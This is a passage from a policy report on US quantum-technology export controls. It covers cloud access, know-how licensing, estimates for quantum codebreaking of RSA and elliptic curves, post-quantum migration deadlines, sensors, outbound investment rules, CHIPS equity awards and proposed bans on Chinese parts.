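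Even with good checks, cloud controls would do more against criminals than against China. The Chinese government has its own quantum industry and would be unlikely to send its most sensitive codebreaking jobs to an American company. A criminal group could not build a quantum computer capable of codebreaking, but it might try to rent one. The customer checks and mock orders used for synthetic DNA would therefore suit quantum cloud providers better than sellers of quantum hardware.

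There is also a case for giving Chinese users cloud access. A provider can close an account at once, whereas a buyer can keep using an exported machine for years. The provider also learns something about what its users are working on. If American companies exclude Chinese researchers, they lose this information and give Chinese cloud services more customers. Allowing access to ordinary machines therefore seems worthwhile, provided operators tighten their checks before the machines become dangerous.

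### Software and know-how

Software is harder to withhold than time on a machine. The US quantum rule of 2024 covers some software and know-how, but American export rules generally exempt published material. A Chinese team can therefore read a paper describing a better error-correcting code and try it on its own machine. The government has little hope of recalling an idea once it is public, as with the RSA algorithm in the 1970s. IonQ also says that using software on a provider's server isn't controlled unless the user downloads it.

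Unpublished know-how is easier to protect, because often only a few people have it. An engineer may know which step in making a qubit chip most often ruins it, or how to stop a refrigerator from leaking. US law treats giving controlled know-how to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". In principle, an American laboratory that would need a licence to send something to China could also need one to show it to a Chinese colleague.

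The 2024 rule doesn't require deemed-export licences for people from most countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a Chinese-born researcher who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. For people from China, Russia, Iran and other listed countries, the bureau treated the technologies in the rule quite differently from one another.

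| Know-how | Staff from listed countries who already had access on 6 September 2024 | Staff from listed countries hired later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantum | No licence needed | General licence, with annual reports |
| Gate-all-around transistors, used in the newest chips | General licence, with annual reports | Individual licence |
| Metal 3D printing | No licence needed | Individual licence |
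| Certain chip-etching tools | No licence needed | No licence needed |

A general licence gives a group of people access without individual applications. The employer must send BIS an annual report with roughly the information an individual application would contain, and must tell BIS within 30 days if anyone in the group leaves. If someone's access worries BIS, it can require a licence for that person.

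### Why quantum researchers got a general licence

BIS wrote that individual licences would be "devastating" to progress in the field, for two main reasons. First, quantum research depends on ideas from laboratories around the world, so organisations that can absorb new ones quickly have an advantage. Second, there aren't enough experts. Temporary residents earn more than half of the quantum-related degrees awarded in the United States, and companies abroad are becoming more attractive employers, partly because foreigners don't know whether American immigration rules will let them stay.

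The figure of more than half shows how much the field relies on foreigners, but it overstates how many people a licence requirement would affect. It covers graduates rather than employees, and many of them come from countries that aren't listed, such as India. BIS gave no figure for people from listed countries. If they made up, for example, a third of temporary residents, individual licences would affect a little over a sixth of graduates. That would still be a serious loss for a small field, and some researchers might leave before BIS decided their cases.

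BIS seemed to want better figures. It asked companies and universities how many people would need licences if it withdrew the general one, what share of the workforce those people made up, and whether the change would affect where organisations put their laboratories. It also asked how else it could address the security concerns. BIS said it would use the answers when considering whether to require individual licences later, so the general licence is more provisional than settled.

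BIS had different reasons for its approach to transistors, noting that chip know-how is generally proprietary, so companies already limit access to it, vet their staff and make them sign confidentiality agreements. An individual licence adds one more check to an already fairly closed system. In quantum computing, much of the important work is still published, so a licence would protect less and could cut off more collaboration.

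This difference may not last. As quantum companies start to make more machines, they will have more manufacturing secrets and more reason to keep them. Licences would then protect more, although companies would still need foreign engineers.

An obvious drawback of the general licence is that a Chinese engineer can learn to make a large dilution refrigerator at an American company and then go home, even though BIS would normally refuse a licence to sell one to a Chinese laboratory. Annual reports do little to prevent this. An engineer could join a company, learn a valuable technique and leave within a few months, and BIS might not receive the employer's notice of the departure until the engineer had left the country.

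Refusing an engineer access can also hurt the American company, because the engineer could take a job in Europe or China and the company would lose their work. If Nguyen is right that quantum controls mainly regulate research, the rules for researchers may matter more than the number of qubits at which a computer needs a licence.

BIS was probably right to keep the laboratories open to foreign researchers. The United States loses some know-how when they go home, but it gains from their work while they are in the country, and many would like to stay. BIS could reduce this loss by requiring individual licences only for a few manufacturing techniques that Chinese companies clearly lack. Making the best amplifiers for reading out qubits is a good candidate, since PostQuantum found no commercial Chinese supplier. Such a narrow requirement would affect staff at a few companies but not most university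 researchers.

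## What delay would prevent: codebreaking, sensing and other harms

Controls on refrigerators, computers and know-how can slow a Chinese quantum programme but probably can't stop it, since China already makes many of the parts. Their value depends on how much a few years' delay helps. Defenders against codebreaking can use the time to replace the encryption that a quantum computer would break. The delay does much less to protect messages that a rival has already intercepted and stored.

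### What Shor's algorithm breaks

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and it lets a phone check that a software update comes from the manufacturer. Both uses rely on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. With RSA, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to recover them from the product using an ordinary computer. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and provides similar security with much shorter keys.

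In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both problems. It factors a number by finding how long a certain sequence takes to repeat. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026) illustrate the method with the number 77 in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*.

1. Choose a number that shares no factor with 77, such as 18. Multiply it by itself again and again, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The sequence goes 18, 16, 57 and so on, reaches 1 at the 30th power and then repeats.
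2. Halve the 30. The remainder of 18¹⁵ is 43.
3. Take the numbers on either side of 43. The largest factor that 42 shares with 77 is 7, and the largest that 44 shares with it is 11. So 77 = 7 × 11.

Finding the 30 is the only step that needs a quantum computer. The product in an RSA-2048 key has 617 digits, and its sequence is far too long to follow one step at a time. A quantum computer can calculate the sequence for a superposition of exponents, then make most outcomes cancel, so that a measurement reveals how long the sequence takes to repeat. Some starting numbers fail, such as 15, because its sequence repeats after an odd number of steps (five), but a few tries are usually enough.

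Shor's algorithm doesn't work on the ciphers that scramble the message, such as AES. A quantum search for an AES-256 key would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). At a billion steps a second, that is about 10²² years. An eavesdropper would instead attack the key exchange, recover the AES key and use it to read the message.

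### How the estimates fell

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) cut that estimate at least twentyfold without assuming better hardware. Much of the saving came from doing the arithmetic approximately, with thousands of small primes instead of one enormous number, and from packing idle logical qubits more tightly.

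Estimates from 2026 are lower still, but most assume different machines. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses neutral atoms, which can be moved around and so allow denser error-correcting codes. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues at Google, 2026) assumes ordinary superconducting qubits, but considers an attack on the 256-bit elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin. Pappalardo and colleagues assume "cat qubits", superconducting circuits designed to suppress one of the two main kinds of error.

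| Published | Target | Type of qubit | Physical qubits | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | RSA-2048 | Superconducting | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| March 2026 | RSA-2048 | Neutral atoms | About 102,000 | 97 days |
| March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Neutral atoms | About 26,000 | 10 days |
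| October 2026 | RSA-2048 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| October 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Cat qubits | 29,588 | 1 hour |

The cat-qubit figures need the most caution because they assume that a qubit goes about 100 years without a bit flip, one kind of error. *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (Heffernan, 2026) gives 22 seconds as the best peer-reviewed measurement with full quantum control. If the time were one hour, the RSA estimate would double to about 45,000 qubits. Most of the cat-qubit paper's authors work for Alice & Bob, which builds cat qubits, and several of Cain's co-authors work for Oratomic, a neutral-atom company. The drop from 20 million qubits to under a million, however, does not depend on optimistic assumptions about hardware.

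### What this does to the control thresholds

BIS's top band, which starts at 2,000 qubits, should still cover every machine able to break RSA-2048. The smallest circuit in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs 1,306 logical qubits. Storing that many would take more than 4,000 physical qubits, even with the densest codes that Cain and colleagues use.

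Falling estimates of the qubits needed to break RSA-2048 have shortened the warning time that the thresholds give. When BIS published its rule in September 2024, a codebreaking machine seemed to need 10,000 times as many qubits as the top threshold. On the cat-qubit estimate, it needs 11 times as many. If the largest machines doubled their qubit count every year, the time between crossing the threshold and breaking RSA-2048 would have shrunk from about 13 years to three and a half. Nguyen's complaint that the bands regulate hypothetical machines is therefore weaker than it was in 2025.

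However, if cat qubits worked as hoped, refrigerator controls that relied on the volume of equipment needed would lose most of their effect. A million-qubit machine would need 1,000 refrigerators today, which no buyer could collect quietly. At the same number of qubits per refrigerator, 22,593 cat qubits would need only 23, and Liangyi alone may have sold nearly that many in 2025. They would also need about 900 litres of helium-3 instead of 40,000.

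Export licences also don't cover the mathematics. Li and colleagues, at a company and at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used AI language models to search for a version of Gidney's circuit that needs fewer demanding operations. One run of Gidney's circuit takes about 700 million of these operations, and an attack needs about nine runs, or some 6.5 billion operations. The Beijing team got the total below one billion, but their version needs more logical qubits. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026), from Singapore, described part of the same reduction that month.

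Babbush and colleagues tried to slow this down by arguing that researchers should stop publishing the details of better attacks, and by releasing only a cryptographic proof that their own circuits existed. Within about three months, other researchers had openly published a design that needed comparable resources for the main step of the attack. Such secrecy may delay rivals a little, but only while they are less skilled than the people keeping the secret.

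If a rival's quantum computers double in size every year, export controls that delay it by two years leave its machines a quarter of the size they would have been. Gidney's paper cut the size of the machine needed for codebreaking by a factor of twenty, which is equivalent to more than four years of growth at that rate.

### When the machine might arrive

Some experts see a significant chance of a codebreaking quantum computer between 2029 and 2031, according to *Why the race is on to protect encryption* (The Korea Times, 2026). Ivezic (2026) reports in *Aaronson Warns* that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said hardware specialists now expect one around 2029.

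The early end of that range looks ambitious. The US government's target for late 2028 is a machine that can complete 100,000 hard operations, and one run of Gidney's circuit needs roughly 7,000 times as many. A machine in 2029 would have to close most of that gap in about a year. But a government still has to plan for one, because replacing encryption takes so long.

### The replacement and its deadlines

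Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers, so a bank or a ministry can adopt it without quantum equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards for it in 2024. The two main standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. A key's owner has a secret that makes certain problems on the grid easy to solve. Anyone without the secret would have to search the grid, which seems impractical even for a quantum computer. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, says 73 percent of the human traffic on its network already uses post-quantum encryption.

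Governments have moved more slowly. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14412. It requires all federal agencies to finish a pilot migration by the end of 2027, according to Washington Technology's *New EO puts a clock on quantum-safe encryption* (2026). Their most important systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys by 31 December 2030, and to sign data by 31 December 2031. These deadlines are four to five years earlier than the old government-wide target of 2035, according to The Hacker News (2026). Other systems still have until 2035, and systems that handle classified information follow a separate schedule.

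Replacing vulnerable key exchange is more urgent than replacing vulnerable signatures, because a rival can record an encrypted message now and decrypt it years later. A forged signature is useful only if somebody still trusts that type of signature when the forger has a quantum computer.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack, found by an internal version of its AI model Claude, on the family of lattice problems behind both replacement standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that, against the standards as deployed, the attack takes vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impractical. The method has an advantage only on much larger versions of the problems. The group expects improvements, but nobody knows whether they will ever matter in practice. It advised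 organisations to keep migrating, to combine schemes based on different mathematics, and to build systems that can switch schemes quickly.

Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once. The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to current cryptography, as MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports. The two messages are compatible, because delaying the migration would leave people with RSA and elliptic curves, which a far smaller quantum computer could break.

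### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether an organisation is moving fast enough. Let X be the number of years its data must stay secret, Y the years it needs to migrate, and Z the years until a rival has a capable machine. The organisation is in trouble if

X + Y > Z

The last message under the old encryption, sent in year Y, must stay secret for X years, until year X + Y. If a quantum computer that can break that encryption arrives in an earlier year, Z, a rival can read secrets that still matter from year Z to year X + Y.

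Suppose the machine arrives at the end of 2031, so Z is 5, and export controls could delay it by two years. The priority federal systems have four years to change how they agree on keys. Many companies will take longer, since past changes of this kind took 10 to 15 years, according to the NIST cryptographer Dustin Moody.

| Case | X | Y | Years of exposure if Z = 5 | Years of exposure if Z = 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
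| Priority federal system, two-year secrets | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Priority federal system, 15-year secrets | 15 | 4 | 14 | 12 |
| Slow company, two-year secrets | 2 | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The delay eliminates the problem for the first system but leaves most of it in place for the other two. Delay helps most when an organisation has already started migrating to quantum-resistant encryption and its secrets only need protecting for a short time.

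A two-year delay could also matter a lot for signatures. They mostly don't have to stay secret or valid for long, so the risk depends on whether they are replaced before a codebreaking machine arrives. The federal deadline for replacing them is five years away. If a machine arrived at the end of 2029, forgers would have two years to exploit the old signatures, and a two-year delay would close that gap. The exception is equipment with the old signature check built into its hardware, which the NSA warns may be difficult or impossible to update. That equipment can stay vulnerable for as long as it remains in service.

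Speeding up the migration is a cheaper way to get the same result. By the inequality, taking a year off the migration helps as much as delaying the machine's arrival by a year, and a government can speed up its own migration without persuading Finland or Japan to cooperate. Executive Order 14412 brought its deadlines forward by more than the two years of delay assumed here for export controls, at least on paper. Jean-Francois Bobier of Boston Consulting Group puts the cost of migrating at 2.5 to 5 percent of one year's IT budget, spread over several years. Delaying the machine could even do harm if it made people complacent. An organisation that responded to two extra years by migrating two years later would gain nothing, and one that put off migrating for longer than that would be worse off.

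### Messages already recorded

Upgrading encryption cannot protect a message that a rival has already copied. Eurasia Review's *NATO’s Quantum Deadline Starts Before Q-Day* gives the example of an engineer who sends an ally an infrastructure design in 2026 that will remain sensitive for 15 years. If someone intercepts it and has a quantum computer that can decrypt it by the end of 2031, the design is exposed for about ten years. A two-year delay would reduce that to about eight. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

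Delaying a rival's codebreaking quantum computer fully protects only the secrets that expire during the delay. If messages must stay secret for 15 years and controls delay the computer from the end of 2031 to the end of 2033, the delay protects those sent in 2017 and 2018. Earlier messages would no longer need secrecy by the end of 2031, and later ones could be read while they still need to be secret. To protect all such messages sent up to the end of 2026, controls would have to hold the rival back until the end of 2041, and nothing in the record of chip or refrigerator controls suggests that they could.

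This harm is limited because an early machine will be slow and most web connections use a fresh key for each session. Discussions of stored traffic often leave this out. At ten days per elliptic-curve key, the neutral-atom machine in the table could decrypt about 36 sessions a year. The cat-qubit machine, at an hour per key, could decrypt about 8,500. The owner of either machine would have to choose targets carefully, and most recorded traffic would stay unread for years. Older systems that used one RSA key for many sessions are more vulnerable, because breaking that key exposes all of those sessions.

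The slow machines also weaken the case for concentrating controls on superconducting hardware. Babbush and colleagues point out that a fast machine could break a Bitcoin key within minutes, while a payment is waiting for confirmation, and that machines built from atoms or ions are probably too slow for this. But a spy who wants to read a stored diplomatic cable can wait ten days. A ban on the refrigerators that superconducting machines need might therefore postpone the theft of cryptocurrency in transit but do little to delay espionage.

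Some bitcoins are in the same position as recorded messages, because a delay postpones their theft but can't prevent it. More than 1.7 million bitcoins are locked to exposed public keys of an early type. Many of these coins are probably abandoned, and only an owner who still has the private key can move them to a safer address.

### Sensors have no software fix

Better sensors pose a different problem, because a country can't protect itself from a rival's accurate navigation by updating its software. A missile or submarine without satellite signals works out its position by measuring its own acceleration, and small errors build up quickly. If the accelerometer reads wrongly by a steady amount a, the error in position after time t is at first about

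½ × a × t²

An error of one ten-thousandth of gravity in measuring acceleration puts a vehicle's calculated position off by about 180 metres after ten minutes. A quantum accelerometer lets a cloud of cold atoms fall and measures their motion with laser pulses. All atoms of one isotope are identical, so its readings should drift much less than those of a mechanical device. It also needs no outside signal that an enemy could jam.

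The claims for submarine detection deserve more scepticism. A submarine disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and a quantum magnetometer can pick up very weak disturbances, but the submarine's field weakens with the cube of the distance. A sensor ten times as sensitive can therefore detect it from only about twice as far away (the cube root of 10 is 2.15). Waves and magnetic rocks also produce signals, which a better sensor picks up just as well. Navies can also reduce the magnetism of their hulls, but this helps only against magnetic sensors, whereas post-quantum cryptography would protect against any machine running Shor's algorithm.

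A two-year delay in sensing is therefore worth two years of military advantage, and no migration would make it unnecessary. But the delay would be hard to achieve. CNAS ranks China nearly level with the United States in sensing, and Chinese companies already sell the kind of lasers that atomic sensors need. The 2024 rule added no entries for sensors, but older control lists cover sensitive magnetometers, gravity meters and navigation equipment based on their performance, whether or not they use quantum effects. Performance is a better basis for controls than qubit count because it is what military buyers want. The lists still leave many sensor parts uncontrolled.

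### Harms without a single replacement

Engineered pathogens and advanced AI also lack a general remedy. A vaccine works against one pathogen or a few related ones, and the first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. Better ventilation, masks and early detection help against many pathogens, but no country can adopt a standard that makes infection impossible. Synthesis screening is therefore meant to prevent people from making dangerous pathogens in the first place.

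Advanced AI can do harm in many unrelated ways, so a fix for one leaves the others. For example, a company can repair the software flaws that a model finds without making anyone harder to deceive. The lattice attack shows that AI can also weaken a remedy for a different threat. Delay is more valuable where no remedy exists yet, because it may be the only protection available, but someone has to use the time to develop one. The remedy for codebreaking already exists, and the remaining work is mostly taking inventory, purchasing and replacing old equipment.

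If codebreaking were the only concern, the case for long-lasting export controls would be weaker for quantum computers than for AI chips. It would weaken further once the remaining federal systems have migrated, which is due by 2035, because a new codebreaking machine would then threaten only old recordings and systems that still had not migrated.

### Advantage as a reason for controls

Many supporters of controls want to protect encryption, but they also want the United States and its allies to have the first useful quantum computers because of the machines' other possible uses. The White House pursued both aims in June 2026, when it issued the encryption order and, on the same day, launched a federal effort to develop the world's most advanced quantum technologies (Cooley, *Quantum Computing EOs Create Immediate Compliance Deadlines, New Federal Partnership Opportunities*, 2026). When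 BIS listed 22 Chinese organisations in 2024, it also cited China's quantum capabilities in general.

The technical part of this argument is sound. The FeMoco calculation requires about as large a machine as breaking RSA-2048 does, and it would still be worth doing after everyone had changed their encryption. Similar calculations might lead to better catalysts, batteries or explosives. A country that had such a machine two years before its rival could file the first patents, train the first specialists and keep military results to itself.

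The size of the advantage is much harder to estimate. Nobody has yet made money from a quantum calculation that an ordinary computer couldn't do, and a two-year lead matters only if it lasts or leads to another advantage that lasts. Some of the benefit would also reach China, since a Chinese company can buy a better battery without owning the computer that helped design it. The controls definitely reduce small suppliers' sales in exchange for this uncertain gain.

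The broader aim also makes allied support harder to keep. Finland can explain to Bluefors why it should give up customers to keep a codebreaking machine out of Chinese hands, but it would have more trouble justifying that loss to protect an American commercial lead. The WTO's security exception was not written for that purpose either. Governments that want to keep controls after the encryption problem is solved will need to name the military uses they have in mind, most of which are still speculative.

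## Investment rules, public funding and import limits

An export licence requirement can stop Bluefors from selling a refrigerator to a Chinese laboratory, but it doesn't prevent an American fund from investing in a Chinese company that makes a substitute. It also can't keep a small Western supplier in business after it loses its Chinese customers. Governments have other tools for these problems. In 2026 the US government proposed stricter investment rules and took shares in quantum companies. Some specialists also want it to bar Chinese parts.

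### American money in Chinese companies

Since 2 January 2025, Treasury rules have banned many American investments in Chinese companies that develop quantum computers or make critical parts for them, such as dilution refrigerators and two-stage pulse tubes. Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, part of the same defence bill as the BIOSECURE Act.

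The Treasury proposed new rules under the Act on 22 October 2026. They would extend the quantum restrictions to software, algorithms and more uses of sensors and networks, according to K&L Gates' *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). They would also cover companies in Russia, Iran and several other countries. The public can comment until 7 December, and the Act calls for final rules by 13 March 2027. The existing rules apply in the meantime.

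An investment rule can avoid performance thresholds by depending on what a company does. The Treasury wants to drop its computing thresholds for AI and ban covered investments in any company that develops an AI system. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) reports the Treasury's explanation that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". BIS has the same difficulty setting thresholds for qubits, and its limits don't cover the leading quantum computers of 2025.

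Adding algorithms would also fill a gap in export licensing, which generally exempts published work. But a team that finds a more efficient way to factor large numbers may need little money, and Chinese quantum companies don't seem short of it. Origin Quantum raised 3 billion yuan (about $410 million) in June 2026, more than four times what the US government is giving most of the American companies it supports. American investors might matter more for their contacts and experience than for their money.

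The restrictions also exempt most ordinary purchases of publicly traded shares. If Shanghai-listed Hexin completes its purchase of the refrigerator maker Liangyi, an American fund could probably still own a small part of Liangyi by buying Hexin's shares. The rules mainly affect private investments and those that give the investor a say in running the company.

Violators could face a fine of twice the value of the deal, and the Treasury could make them sell the investment. National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the Treasury received roughly 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. That figure is a poor guide to interest in Chinese quantum companies, because the current rules ban the covered quantum deals instead of requiring a notification. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with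 Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) calls the proposed prohibitions unusually broad for an administration that has mostly been relaxed about technology controls.

### Foreign takeovers

A rival that can't buy a supplier's products might try to acquire the company instead. In the United States, CFIUS, a committee led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of companies, and the president can block them. The COINS Act covers American investment abroad, so it doesn't change this system.

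Takeover screening is partly tied to export controls. US law treats many export-controlled goods as critical technologies, and some foreign investors must notify CFIUS before buying into a company that makes them. When BIS adds a type of refrigerator to its export control list, it can therefore also make it harder for foreign investors to buy the manufacturer.

Allies also screen one another's purchases. Denmark refused to let Hamamatsu of Japan buy the laser maker NKT Photonics in 2023, then approved the sale in 2024. Such screening may be sensible, but it can delay money that a small company needs.

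Screening is also designed to catch buyers with bad intentions, but a friendly buyer can close a product line for ordinary business reasons, as ams OSRAM did with Vixar's chip-sized lasers. A government that wants to keep such a product available can require the new owner to continue making it, but a long-term purchase order would give the owner a better reason to do so.

### What Executive Order 14413 does

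President Trump signed Executive Order 14413 on 22 June 2026. The order, published as the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), requires federal agencies to work on both supply and denial.

- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 20 September, to report on a plan to analyse quantum supply chains and remove obstacles to manufacturing.
- Four agencies had until 20 October to plan how to get more components made in the United States. They could use prizes or advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if somebody succeeds in making it.
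- The State and Commerce Departments have until 19 December to report on their work with allies, which includes matching investment restrictions and export controls.

An advance market commitment suits quantum components quite well. Small demand keeps suppliers from investing, and CNAS points out that the resulting high prices and long waits keep demand small. A guaranteed order can break that cycle, and the government pays only if the product works. But the government has to specify the product in advance, which is risky when the next generation of machines may need different parts.

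The order provides no new money and depends on what Congress appropriates. Semafor described the June orders as emphasising coordination over sweeping investments, and quantum companies told Semafor that the quantum order hadn't materially changed how they operated. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that the order imposes no new export controls, but advises companies to expect some.

### Federal shares in nine companies

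The larger sums come from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. In May 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) signed letters of intent to give nine companies $2.013 billion, in return for a minority stake in each. Most of these letters have since become contracts. *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that five became final on 8 September, and IBM (2026) announced its own contract on 16 September.

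| Company | What it makes | Award, up to | Made final in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM, through its subsidiary Anderon | Superconducting wafers | $1 billion | 16 September |
| GlobalFoundries | Chips for several modalities | $375 million | 8 September |
| Quantinuum | Trapped-ion computers | $100 million | 8 September |
| PsiQuantum | Photonic computers | $100 million | 8 September |
| D-Wave | Annealers and superconducting computers | $100 million | 8 September |
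| Rigetti | Superconducting computers | $100 million | 8 September |
| Atom Computing | Neutral-atom computers | $100 million | 13 November |
| Diraq | Silicon-spin computers | $38 million | 24 November |
| Infleqtion | Neutral-atom computers | $100 million | Apparently still pending |

Two months before the letters, CNAS complained that less than 12 percent of federal quantum funding since 2018 had gone to enabling technologies and manufacturing infrastructure. The awards partly address this, because 68 percent of the money is for the two foundries, which make chips for other companies as well as for their own projects. But none of the nine recipients is mainly a supplier of refrigerators, lasers or isotopes.

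Some of the money should reach such suppliers indirectly. Quantinuum (2026) expects its award to help bring in Monarch Quantum, an American company that plans to make lasers and optical parts for Quantinuum's machines. Rigetti (2026) will use part of its award to develop a new type of cryostat, the cold chamber that holds the chip. CNAS is sceptical of relying on computer makers to pass demand down to their suppliers, an approach it says has not built a strong enough supplier base so far. It prefers programmes in which computer makers and suppliers develop parts together, and Quantinuum's arrangement with Monarch may come close to that.

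The awards are also less generous than they look. *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum each gave the government shares worth the full $100 million at signing, while about half of the cash depends on meeting milestones. For these companies, the award is closer to a share sale than to a grant. A small laser maker with no publicly traded shares would find such a deal harder to arrange.

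Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, called the awards illegal, arguing that Congress provided the money for microelectronics research, with a focus on semiconductors (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Ranking Member Lofgren Calls Out Trump Admin for Illegal Use of CHIPS*, 2026). Quantum chips are arguably microelectronics, so IBM's foundry is easier to defend on this ground than work on lasers would be. A Google executive said the company's quantum unit had declined federal funding because the conditions could slow its research, according to The Daily Upside's *IBM Takes a Billion-Dollar Step Toward Becoming Quantum’s Foundry King*.

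The Commerce Department's stakes in several quantum computer makers also create a conflict of interest, because BIS, which decides whether those companies may export, is part of the department. If Quantinuum applied for a licence to export a successor to Helios, approval could raise the value of the department's shares. The stakes are small and give the government no control, but companies without a federal shareholder have reason to ask whether BIS will treat them equally.

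### The EU Quantum Act

The European Union has been preparing a Quantum Act. CNAS reported in March 2026 that the act would favour supply chains "Made in Europe" and reduce dependence on China and the United States.

A preference for European goods might do little for Bluefors, which already leads the world market. It would help European computer makers more, since they compete with IBM and others for public orders. If the United States responded by favouring American refrigerators, Bluefors could lose more sales there than it gained in Europe, although its factory in New York State might protect it. CNAS warns that broad American tariffs and Europe's push for self-sufficiency can each cut suppliers off from materials and customers.

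### Reserves of helium-3 and other isotopes

Isotope supply is among the cheapest weaknesses to fix. CNAS recommends that the Department of Energy's isotope programme, or a similar body, stockpile helium-3, silicon-28, rubidium-87 and caesium-133, recycle what it can and support refining. All four isotopes can be stored for decades without noticeable decay, whereas stockpiled lasers would soon be out of date.

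A useful reserve of helium-3 would be affordable. At 20 litres each, 200 refrigerators need 4,000 litres, which would cost $10 million to $12 million at the prices CNAS gives, roughly a tenth of one of the $100 million awards. Constanza Vidal Bustamante told ChinaTalk that the department could set aside part of its inventory for quantum uses. But 4,000 litres is 40 to 50 percent of what the United States distributes in a year, so officials would have to fill the reserve slowly or leave other buyers short. Gas recovered from old neutron detectors would ease that problem.

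A reserve makes it harder to cut off American laboratories' supplies, especially of silicon-28 and rubidium-87, for which Russia is an important source. It gives the United States no extra power over China, which has its own sources of helium-3.

Other weaknesses would cost more to fix, but still little compared with the nine awards. The helium-3 reserve, American production of crystals for optical isolators, and capacity for thin-film lithium niobate would together cost at most about $320 million on the estimates given earlier, or 16 percent of the $2.013 billion for the awards. Running costs would add to this, since the market may be too small to support the new plants.

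### Barring Chinese parts

A government can also protect domestic suppliers by keeping out a rival country's products. Vidal Bustamante said on ChinaTalk that the United States should block imports of Chinese lasers like those PreciLasers sells, because they are subsidized and suspected of being copied. She expected the quantum industry to dislike the idea, and warned that an overnight ban could cause serious problems for American developers.

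Zachary Yerushalmi's example of refrigerator wiring shows why. Most experimental setups need a new "wiring tree", the assembly of cables that runs down through the refrigerator to the chip. He reported a tenfold price difference, which he said persists even after tariffs. At that ratio, some groups could buy only a tenth as many wiring trees under a ban and run about a tenth as many experiments, though he said the relationship isn't exactly linear. He gave no price list, so the ratio is somewhat uncertain.

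The loss depends on how much of an experiment's cost is wiring. If Chinese wiring makes up a share s of the cost, and its replacement costs ten times as much, a laboratory with a fixed budget can afford

1 ÷ (1 + 9s)

of its previous experiments.

| Wiring's share of the cost before a ban | Experiments the laboratory can still afford |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 25% | 31% |
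| 100% | 10% |

Yerushalmi's figure of a tenth therefore applies only to a group that spends its whole experimental budget on wiring. A group that spends 10 percent of its budget on wiring would still lose nearly half its experiments. A rich company might lose none, because slow cooling already limits each refrigerator to roughly one test a week. University groups and young companies would bear most of the burden.

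American wiring makers would gain, but perhaps not much. If laboratories kept their wiring budgets the same, the American makers would receive only what the Chinese makers had earned before, and would supply a tenth as many assemblies. The government could instead pay the price difference so that the experiments could continue. The extra cost per assembly would be the same, but taxpayers would pay it openly and laboratories would not have to cut their work. A tariff would have to reach 900 percent to raise the Chinese price to the American one.

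Chris Miller asked on the podcast where a ban would stop, since even a data centre has screws and light bulbs. Vidal Bustamante would make the sophisticated inputs domestically and worry less about the simple ones, but she admitted she had no very clear line. By her test, lasers are a good candidate for a ban. They also go into sensors and defence equipment, and the United States has companies that could supply more of them. Wiring is a poor candidate, at least until a supplier in an allied country can make it more cheaply.

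Security concerns may justify slightly different import limits. Yerushalmi worried that a Chinese part could contain a hidden chip that listens to experiments or sabotages them. Such a chip is easier to hide in laser controllers and other electronics than in cables, and the risk is greater in a military sensor than in a university refrigerator.

The BIOSECURE Act is a model for combining these tests, because it restricts what federal agencies and their contractors buy but not private work. A similar quantum rule could bar Chinese lasers and electronics from equipment the government buys for defence, while letting university laboratories keep using them. Quantum sensors will need large numbers of lasers sooner than quantum computers will, so the rule would give American laser makers a growing market without taking cheap parts away from researchers. The rule would have to exempt thin-film lithium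 niobate for several years, because the United States has no commercial-scale supply of the wafers.

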